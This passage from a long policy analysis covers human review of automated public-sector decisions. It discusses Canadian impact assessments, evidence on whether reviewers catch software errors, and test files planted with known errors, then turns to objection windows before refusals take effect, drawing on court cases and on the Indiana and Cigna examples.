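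In Canada's employment insurance programme, for example, officials recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim, which has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, prepared with an earlier version of the questionnaire, describes a machine learning model for older claims that are dormant or closed. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the items with no predicted change, and officers could work on the rest.

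The department reported that the model identified unchanged claims accurately 90% of the time. It recognised that the model could, at worst, misclassify someone entitled to a higher benefit, but it rated the economic impact as little to none. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I. That rating may be fair for a single claimant who loses a few dollars. But if the 90% means that one closure in ten is wrong, every 100,000 closures would include 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. It could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that really are unchanged, which wouldn't show how many closures are wrong.

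The department planned random manual checks of claims with no predicted change, which is the right kind of review for type B decisions. Officers would also recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. This safeguard is weaker because Level I systems did not have to notify claimants, and few people ask about a recalculation they don't know about. The 2024 draft of the directive proposed a general public notice at every level. It also proposed that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to correct the system, which would help them find errors too small for anyone to appeal.

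Managers can also require sign-off for changes to a system's overall behaviour. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI divides a company's limited safety-testing effort among possible risks, and a human must approve any very large shift. Joan's agency could similarly require a director's signature whenever the refusal rate moves by more than two percentage points in a month. That would catch a faulty update that caused thousands of wrongful refusals, even if each one looked plausible.

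### Letting software approve but not refuse

A simpler way to weigh impact is to treat approvals and refusals differently. Nowak (2026) proposes a strict version of this rule in *AllotNet*, a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". In his design, the software ranks households, while a person sets the weight of each criterion, can ask why a household ranked where it did, and makes the decisions. Nowak argues that automation can move quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must move slowly where it deprives someone of aid. He has trained the model only on an invented population. He also compared its scores with food consumption data from four real household surveys, but that doesn't show how well aid workers would handle the queue.

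The expected-loss rule often gives the same result. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant $20,000, while a wrong approval costs the agency $1,000 before the next annual check. If 2% of each kind of decision are wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, reviewing a refusal prevents an average loss of $200 and reviewing an approval prevents an average loss of $10. If each review costs $25, only refusals need a human signature.

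Canada's immigration department, IRCC, goes further and does not let its software even propose a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. The tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of them. An officer also carries out the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. IRCC's 2024 *Question Period Note* gives the same assurance for all its automated systems. Software has sometimes completed the approval too, as in a temporary scheme for Ukrainians described in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

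Withholding the recommendation improves on ordinary sign-off. Joan's caseworker opened a file that already contained a proposed refusal, and automation bias would have made it harder for her to disagree. An IRCC officer sees no proposed refusal, but she may still suspect that something is wrong with any file the tool did not approve, so it helps if she knows that most such applicants qualify.

The rule works best where one person's approval takes nothing from anyone else. Canada can grant a visitor record without using up another applicant's place, and quick approvals give officers more time for the remaining files. That time matters when delays are long. Immigration News Canada, reporting on a similar tool for study permit extensions, put the average wait for an extension at 162 days.

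When the budget is fixed, approving one applicant can mean refusing another. Suppose a fund can make 1,000 payments and receives 3,000 applications. If software approves 900, officers can approve only 100 of the remaining 2,100, however carefully they read them. The officers sign every refusal, but the software's approvals have already ensured that at least 2,000 of those applicants will get nothing.

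In Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to find the poorest households, each wrong approval took a place from an eligible household. Nowak reports that in the rural evaluation, 47% of the households selected were eligible (precision), and the programme selected 47% of eligible households (recall). These shares can be equal only if the number of places equals the number of eligible households, so for every 100 places, 53 went to households outside the target group and 53 eligible households missed out. Abandoning the software would not have solved the problem, because the government's alternative of choosing by area would have excluded between 55% and 67% of eligible households.

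An agency with a fixed budget therefore has to review approvals as well as refusals, at least near the cutoff where the money runs out. It could keep all approvals provisional until it has ranked every application, then have people compare the cases just above and below the cutoff. It could also reserve some of the money for applicants whom the software ranks low but a caseworker finds eligible. Both options slow payments, which is a serious problem in a famine and a smaller one in an annual grant round. Nowak's design gives people some control over the whole list by letting them set the weights, but they would still need to see who loses a place when a weight changes.

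### Ways around a threshold

Any threshold gives managers who want to avoid review a reason to split one decision into several that each fall below it. If an agency needs a signature to cut a care payment by more than $1,000 a year, its software could make four cuts of $900 and take away $3,600 a year without a signature. The threshold should apply to the total change for each person over a period, such as twelve months.

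Managers can also split a system into several tools, each of which appears to play a minor part. One might summarise Joan's file, a second score it and a third place it in a queue. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* addresses part of this problem. The directive applies to software that contributes at any point in the process, including tools that score clients, summarise their information or filter job candidates, even if an officer makes the final decision. A department could still assess the three tools as separate projects and give each a modest score, unless someone insists on assessing their combined effect.

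The guide also leaves out software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal rules. This keeps trivial tools out of the process, but it also exempts software in which one wrongly copied formula can underpay everyone on a benefit. Departments must reassess a system after changing its capabilities or the group it covers, but they need not reassess it after retraining that has no significant effect on how it works. Departments judge for themselves what is significant, so a series of small changes could add up to a very different system without a new assessment.

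It is harder to stop departments from scoring their own systems too low, because the people who want the system answer the questions about its impact. They rate how much it could affect someone's health or income, how long the effects could last and whether anyone could reverse them. Under the instructions, they select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never studied the effects of its mistakes can therefore get a lower score than one that has studied them and found harm. Defaulting to the highest-scoring option would be safer, because a department could then lower its score only by finding out the answer.

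Employment and Social Development Canada's answers show how much room there is for judgment. It described its recalculation model as partial automation that supports an officer, although the aim was to close items with no predicted change and have officers check only some of them. It also answered that employment insurance clients were not particularly vulnerable. Both answers may have been honest, but a claimants' organisation might have answered differently.

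Expert reviewers could challenge such answers. According to guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), a peer review examines the impact assessment as well as the system's technical soundness. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that scores its own system at Level I avoids having that score reviewed. Under the 2024 draft, the senior official responsible for the programme must approve the assessment. This identifies who approved it, but that person probably wants the project to go ahead. Departments must publish their assessments, and outsiders can look up systems in Canada's public AI register, but they would have to notice a doubtful score and persuade someone to act on it. Random outside audits of Level I and II assessments would give departments a better reason to answer carefully.

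The hardest case is a ranking that affects the outcome without formally deciding it. IRCC's software sorts hundreds of thousands of visa applications a year before an officer opens them. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports a study that found this sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. The department maintains that officers control every final decision. Both could be true if officers have less time for files in one queue or approach them with more suspicion.

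Requiring a human signature would change nothing here, because an officer already signs every refusal. Even a Level III rating would require only what the department already does. To find out whether the ranking affects who is approved, the department could take 1,000 files that the software has placed in the slow queue, move a random half to the fast one, and hide the original ranking from the officers. If officers approve 80% of the files moved to the fast queue and 60% of those left in the slow one, then being in the slow queue prevents approval for about one applicant in five. The department should then treat the ranking as an allocation decision and have someone with authority sign off on its criteria before the software sorts any more files.

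## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Reviewing refusals of home care at $25 each is a good use of money if reviewers correct half of the software's mistakes, but not if they correct one in twenty. Most rules on human sign-off assume that reviewers can catch mistakes. Green read 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rarely cite evidence for this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

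The seven stricter documents generally call for a reviewer who has the authority to disagree, understands how the system works and considers all the relevant information. Green doubts that any of this helps much. Judges already have the authority to depart from risk scores, and they often do so in harmful ways. Explanations can make people trust a wrong output more. People rely too much on automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

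He also points out that agencies usually adopt software because they believe it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the reviewer can't see how the software reached it.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that software will hand unusual cases to a person, that reviewers have real authority to overrule it, and that a person and a machine together work better than either alone. But the EDPS is more hopeful than Green and thinks oversight can work if reviewers have the means to intervene, the information to judge an output, real freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people affected.

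### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. Joan's caseworker would make one if she signed the refusal even though a letter in the file showed that the son had moved out. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as could happen if a payment stopped by accident and nobody looked.

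Experiments can measure these mistakes directly, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and even the experienced ones were susceptible. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An agency that adds a one-line reason to each proposed refusal could therefore make its caseworkers less likely to question those refusals.

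Discrimination seems to be especially hard for reviewers to correct. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from one without that protection, and some received none. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

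One likely reason is that a reviewer sees one applicant at a time. A recommendation to reject a qualified woman may look reasonable until someone compares it with the recommendations for a hundred similar men. Better training for individual reviewers wouldn't give them that comparison. The finding about company interests suggests a different problem, that a reviewer may notice unfair treatment and approve it anyway.

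### Why an override rate is hard to read

Outside experiments, nobody usually knows which outputs are wrong, so the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is not enough to establish whether they catch errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have checked carefully and mostly agreed, or they may have barely checked at all.

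The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate. If reviewers change a share o of all outputs and a share e of the outputs are wrong, then even if every change corrects an error,

catch rate ≤ o ÷ e

Poland's profiling of unemployed people shows how low that ceiling can be. From 2014, job centres used software to sort people into three profiles using 24 questions, and the profile determined what kinds of help they could get. About a third of people were put in the third profile, and most of them were offered no support. Counsellors could change the profile, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

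If the software put one person in twenty in the wrong profile, counsellors could have caught at most 11.6% of its mistakes (0.58 ÷ 5), though they could in principle have caught them all if it was wrong only once in 200 cases. The true error rate is unknown, but there are signs that the counsellors weren't simply satisfied with the results. Nearly half of them (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

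A counsellor who disagreed with the software also had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that 69% of the interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less, leaving at most about 15 seconds for each question. Staff feared repercussions if someone later questioned their decision, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. *How Context Matters*, another study of the same system, groups the influences on counsellors' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

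The override rate also did not capture much of the judgment counsellors used. They had to fit people's answers into fixed categories, and the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of self-presentation skills if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors had considerable influence over the result, and sometimes used it to put people where they would get little help.

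Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which personal data it would use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### When overrides add mistakes

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who changes 100 of them can't reduce the number of mistakes, even if she finds all 50, because she also makes 50 correct decisions wrong. When the software is usually right, a reviewer has to be very selective about overriding it to reduce errors.

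*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods for handling the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

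A court that looked only at the average would conclude that judges should stop overriding the algorithm, even though a few of them do it well. It might be better to learn what those few do differently, or to give them the difficult cases. But the court would need a lot of data on each judge to separate skill from luck.

Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. If they had mostly been acting on useful impressions from interviews, their hires should have been better.

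Some overrides that look like mistakes may serve another purpose. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The scores changed the judges' sentences, but the judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A judge who shows mercy to someone with a high score may understand the risk but think other things matter more. But this defence has limits. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

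Laboratory evidence also suggests that combining people with software can make decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone outperformed people. This is a concern for sign-off rules, because institutions often adopt the software on the grounds that it outperforms people.

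### What a reviewer can add

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection, where staff often have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, and required a supervisor's approval to leave certain high-scoring reports uninvestigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a technical fault that had caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs. It compares the scores workers saw with recalculated scores, in a dataset of 11,802 reports.

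Workers investigated 66% of all the reports marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop and 57% of those marked by mistake, a fairly small difference. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated in that range.

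De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some reasons for this. The workers had the details of the call and could look up the original records, including correct versions of data the software had got wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score, which people hired later would not have done. However, the study mainly compares the workers' decisions with the corrected score, so it shows that they could make up for bad inputs but provides much less evidence about whether they would notice a wrong score based on correct data.

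*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and for randomly selected families the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They used the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, and were free to ignore it.

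Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The score predicted only how much danger a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether another investigation would make any difference.

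The trial compared social workers who had the software with social workers who did not. For a sign-off rule, it is more relevant to compare software plus a reviewer with software alone, but legal and practical constraints prevented the researchers from testing that. They estimated it instead, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. This estimate is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries.

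It is also unclear why the social workers did so much better than the judges. Judges can also see things that a risk score leaves out, so extra information can't be the whole explanation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers may have benefited from discussing each case as a group and understanding what went into the score. A caseworker who reads Joan's file alone, with a proposed refusal already on the screen, may have neither advantage.

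The quality of the software may also affect how closely reviewers look for errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, and that the more experienced recruiters drove the effect. This suggests that an agency should measure its reviewers' catch rate again after each big improvement in the software, because the old rate may no longer hold.

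### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch errors may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

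Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies that had produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

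Joan's caseworker could easily end up in the same position. If she has to clear two hundred files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. When a journalist later finds a wrongful refusal, the agency can point out that a trained employee read the file and signed it. Green argues that even if reviewers were good at their job, oversight rules would draw attention away from the leaders who chose the software. He would require those leaders to justify the system and show that oversight works before using it.

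The prospect of blame also affects how people review. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can say they followed the algorithm.

This seems to contradict Elish, since here the software protects the human. But both effects could occur in the same office at different times. On an ordinary day, a caseworker who agrees with the software has an excuse if she is wrong, while one who disagrees has to defend her own decision. After a public scandal, that excuse may no longer protect her, and her signature becomes evidence against her. Since she can't know which refusals will cause a scandal, signing off on the software's decision is still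 her safest choice on most days.

### Planting errors in the queue

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them files containing known mistakes. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS cites as a way to keep reviewers attentive. The system adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed them.

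A benefits agency could start with closed claims where a tribunal, or two experienced caseworkers working separately, established the right answer. Staff outside the review team would change the identifying details, attach a wrong proposal to some claims and a correct one to others, and add the claims to the ordinary queue. Joan's claim would make a good test because it includes a proposed refusal, an outdated household record and a letter showing that her son has left. The testers would keep a list of the planted claims and make sure that no decision on them took effect.

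The planted errors need to be rare. If every fourth file is obviously wrong, reviewers will notice and check more carefully than usual. An agency could mix 1,000 test files, 200 of them with wrong proposals, into 19,000 real ones, so that planted errors make up 1% of the queue. Reviewers should have their normal workload. They can know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests.

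Suppose all the test files contain proposed refusals, and the results are as follows:

| Proposed refusal | Test files | Changed by reviewers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 60 | 30% (catch rate) | 24% to 36% |
| Correct | 800 | 16 | 2% (wrong overrides) | 1% to 3% |

The interval gives a range of plausible values for the true catch rate. Its width depends on the standard error, which is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200), or about 0.032. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 30% catch rate, from roughly 24% to 36%. If reviewers caught 6 errors in a smaller test of 20, the catch rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 50%. The calculation treats the files as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers handled most of them.

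The agency can then work out what its reviewers achieve on real claims. Suppose 5% of the software's refusals are wrong. In every 1,000 refusals, reviewers would correct 15 of the 50 errors and wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct refusals, so the total number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 54. Review could still be worthwhile, because wrongful refusals and wrongful awards do very different amounts of harm. If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $20,000 and a wrongful award costs the agency $1,000, the reviewers prevent $300,000 of harm and cause $19,000. But 35 of every 1,000 people the software refused would still be wrongly denied care after review.

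Recording the kind of error in each file also helps. Suppose half of the 200 errors came from outdated records and half from a model that misjudged accurate data, and reviewers caught 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Sign-off would then give some protection to people like Joan but very little to claimants whose records are correct. The test can't cover errors that nobody at the agency has thought of, so senior staff should also re-examine a random sample of real decisions from scratch.

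Managers should not use the results to punish individual reviewers. If twenty people share the 200 errors, each sees only about ten, which is far too few to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. A low catch rate across the whole team is more likely to reflect the workload, the information on the screen or the difficulty of disagreeing, all of which managers control.

Before running the test, the agency should publish the catch rate it is counting on, because almost any result can be made to look acceptable afterwards. If it approved the software expecting reviewers to halve the number of wrongful refusals, it needs a catch rate of 50%. For decisions as serious as home care, sign-off should count as a safeguard only if the lower end of the interval reaches that figure. That would take about 114 catches out of 200. Sixty catches is a clear failure, since the upper end of the interval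 is only 36%. Sign-off should also fail, whatever the catch rate, if reviewers' wrong overrides do as much harm as their catches prevent.

If an agency's reviewers fail the test, the agency should treat its decisions as automated, much as the EDPS recommends where people rely heavily on a system's advice. It would no longer be able to cite a caseworker's signature as a reason to trust a refusal. It could reduce caseloads, give reviewers better access to the original records and test them again. If they still fail, the agency has to judge the software by its own error rate, and stop using it to refuse care if 50 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 are too many.

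## Setting a deliberation window before a decision takes effect

If an agency's reviewers miss too many planted errors, its managers might lengthen two kinds of deliberation window. A minimum review time makes the reviewer spend at least a set period on a case before approving the result. An objection window leaves time between a refusal and the day it takes effect, so that the claimant can point out a mistake before anything changes for her.

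The two approaches also burden agencies differently. In an agency that decides 10,000 cases a month, a ten-day objection window keeps about 3,300 cases waiting at any moment, but takes almost no staff time unless people object. A 20-minute minimum review creates no queue if the agency has enough reviewers, but takes more than 3,300 reviewer hours a month.

### A hearing before the payments stop

The best-known ruling on objection windows is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had ended their welfare payments or were about to. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with her and then recommended ending her payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could send a written statement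 but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped immediately. She could have a full hearing before an independent state officer only after that. If she won, the city repaid what it had withheld.

The Court held that a hearing had to come before welfare was cut off. Paying the missed benefits later is not enough for someone with no other income, because losing welfare may deprive a recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that people who must spend their days finding food and rent are less able to fight the welfare office. A wrongful cut-off therefore also makes the mistake harder to correct.

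The Court did not object to the seven days as such, although it thought some cases might need longer. It did object that recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. It also required that official to give reasons and to have played no part in the decision under review. By that standard, Joan's ten days would give her little protection if her objection went back to the caseworker who had signed the refusal.

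New York argued that stopping payments promptly saved public money, and that most people accepted the decision anyway. The Court conceded that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people during the wait, but thought that quick hearings could limit the cost. That was optimistic, because New York's rules already required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, and its lawyers admitted that officials did not meet those deadlines. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were committing fraud.

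### When a later hearing is enough

Six years later the Court refused to extend the same protection to disability insurance. A worker named Eldridge had told the agency that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing, but the agency ended his payments.

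In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any extra safeguard. The third is the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require. These factors correspond closely to the harm, error probability, catch rate and review cost in the test for human sign-off, except that the Court weighed them without assigning numbers.

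All three factors went against Eldridge. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so the Court thought a recipient might have savings or family income, or could turn to welfare. Decisions to end benefits usually rested on medical reports, which a doctor can explain well in writing. If payments continued until a hearing, most people would ask for one, and other claimants might eventually bear the cost.

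The first argument looks weak on the facts of the case. The government admitted that more than a year passed between someone losing benefits and getting a decision after a hearing. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that the family's furniture had been repossessed, so he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The second argument may also be hard to apply to software. Powell relied on reports by doctors who had examined the patient. A probability calculated partly from an old household record is much less reliable evidence, so a court could accept *Mathews* and still find that Joan needs a chance to respond.

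*Mathews* sets a constitutional minimum, and Congress soon went beyond it. State agencies were often ending disability benefits wrongly, and federal administrative judges then restored them, according to the summary of a later case on FindLaw. The court in *Trujillo v. Heckler* (vLex) noted that these reversals often took up to two years. *Public Law 97-455* (U.S. Congress, 1983) let recipients choose to keep receiving payments while they appealed to a judge. Those who lost had to repay the money, but the government had to consider waiving the debt if they had appealed in good faith.

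Even this protection depends on the recipient acting quickly. According to a local newspaper column, The Loop's *Social Security says I am no longer disabled* (2017), she has ten days after an unfavourable reconsideration to appeal and choose continued payments, unless she has a good reason for being late. Someone who fears debt or is slow to open her post could easily lose these payments. It would be safer to continue them automatically and let her decline.

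Another US law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, addresses errors like the one in Joan's file. It bars agencies from ending benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, argues that such protections are sound on paper but that enforcement usually depends on someone suing.

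### Omega Young's appeal

Indiana's welfare system is an example of what can happen when a correction arrives too late. *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2016) describes the state's ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare eligibility system. Virginia Eubanks, who wrote a book about automated public services, told NPR (*'Automating Inequality'*) that the state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. The state issued a million denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

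In the autumn of 2008, Omega Young received notice of an appointment to renew her eligibility for Medicaid. She could not attend because she had ovarian cancer, and she called her local office to say that she was in hospital. The state cut off her benefits anyway, for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or her rent, and she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009. The next day she won her appeal, and the state restored all her benefits.

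The appeal reached the right answer and would count as a success on paper, but Young needed somebody to act on her phone call before the cut-off. A missed deadline is a poor reason to end a sick person's benefits automatically, because illness is one of the main reasons people miss deadlines. Her call should have delayed the cut-off until a caseworker had spoken to her.

Indiana ended the IBM contract after less than three years, citing poor performance. In a separate case, *Perdue v. Gargano*, the state's Supreme Court found that the automated system's denial notices explained too little to satisfy due process (Justia). The court still allowed the state to refuse food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate, the ground Indiana had used against Young.

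Similar problems persist in Indiana's Medicaid programme. Indiana Public Media (2026) reported that 22-year-old Ellie Dahlkamp was rationing medication after losing her coverage. According to News From The States, the state had denied her application four days before her documents were due because staff assumed she could not supply them in time. An agency can prevent this failure by blocking staff and software from closing a case until the deadline has passed and someone has read what the person sent.

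Restoring a benefit also takes time. A year earlier, a patient named Brader persuaded the state that it should never have ended her Medicaid. Officials then told her to expect a wait of about two weeks because of a paperwork backlog, although she needed heart medication (Lakeshore Public Media, 2025). If the agency had kept her covered while it checked, the backlog would not have interrupted her coverage.

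### What happens during the wait

The length of an objection window matters less than what the person receives while it is open.

| Decision | During the wait | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a benefit | Payments continue | The agency, if the person no longer qualifies |
| Refusing a new claim | The claimant gets nothing | The claimant, if she qualifies |
| Approving treatment in advance | The patient goes without | The patient |
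| Paying for treatment already given | The bill stays unpaid | The patient or the provider |

A deliberation window protects the claimant if the benefit continues during it, but a window that withholds treatment denies the patient that treatment until it ends, and the denial can become permanent if the patient gets too ill for the treatment to work. Joan's case falls between these two. She has never received the care payment, so her ten days give her a chance to correct the record but no help with daily living. If the agency extended the window to ninety days and she could not appeal until it ended, she would be worse off than with no window.

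For new claims, an agency should let approvals take effect at once and allow at most a short window before refusals do. It could also make provisional payments to people in urgent need, or let claimants end the window early and go straight to the tribunal.

Continuing an existing benefit costs money. Suppose that each month an agency ends benefits of $100 a week for 1,000 people, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. Paying everyone for four more weeks gives $360,000 to the 900 people who no longer qualify. If objections correct all 100 errors in that time, the window is worth its cost if each wrongful interruption would cause more than $3,600 of harm. If objections correct only half of them, the threshold doubles to $7,200. An interruption might do less harm than that to people with savings, but it could easily do more to someone who loses her home or her heart medication.

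The calculation depends on how many people use the window to object. New York told the Court in *Goldberg* that most people accept the end of their benefits, while the majority in *Mathews* expected most people to ask for a hearing if payments continued. Both could be right, because people who are still being paid have more reason to object and are better able to do so.

Cooling-off periods in consumer law seem to be only a limited comparison. In the EU, people who buy something online generally have 14 days to cancel, and they need neither a reason nor evidence, so cancelling is much easier than objecting to an official decision. A low cancellation rate also would not show whether buyers had reconsidered, because satisfied buyers keep their purchases too. An agency could learn more by telephoning a random sample of people who did not object and asking whether they had read the letter, understood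 it and agreed with it.

### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

An objection window matters more when the first review was superficial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. It marked mismatches for refusal, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

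According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a refusal, so it could not rely on patients to find most of the mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It told Becker's (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*) that the process speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. But former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures counted refusals, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them.

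Cigna also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. An unpaid bill usually does less harm than a missed operation, but it can take a long time to resolve. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test.

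Some of the 300,000 refusals may have been correct, but with 1.2 seconds of review per claim, their accuracy depended almost entirely on the list.

### Waiting, or deciding first

A minimum review time would rule out reviews as short as Cigna's, but people can still spend that time agreeing with the software. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think harder. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

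In one design, participants waited 30 seconds before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with having no AI and with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Share who found the right ingredient | AI shown immediately | Made to wait, decide first or ask | No AI |
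|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| On all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

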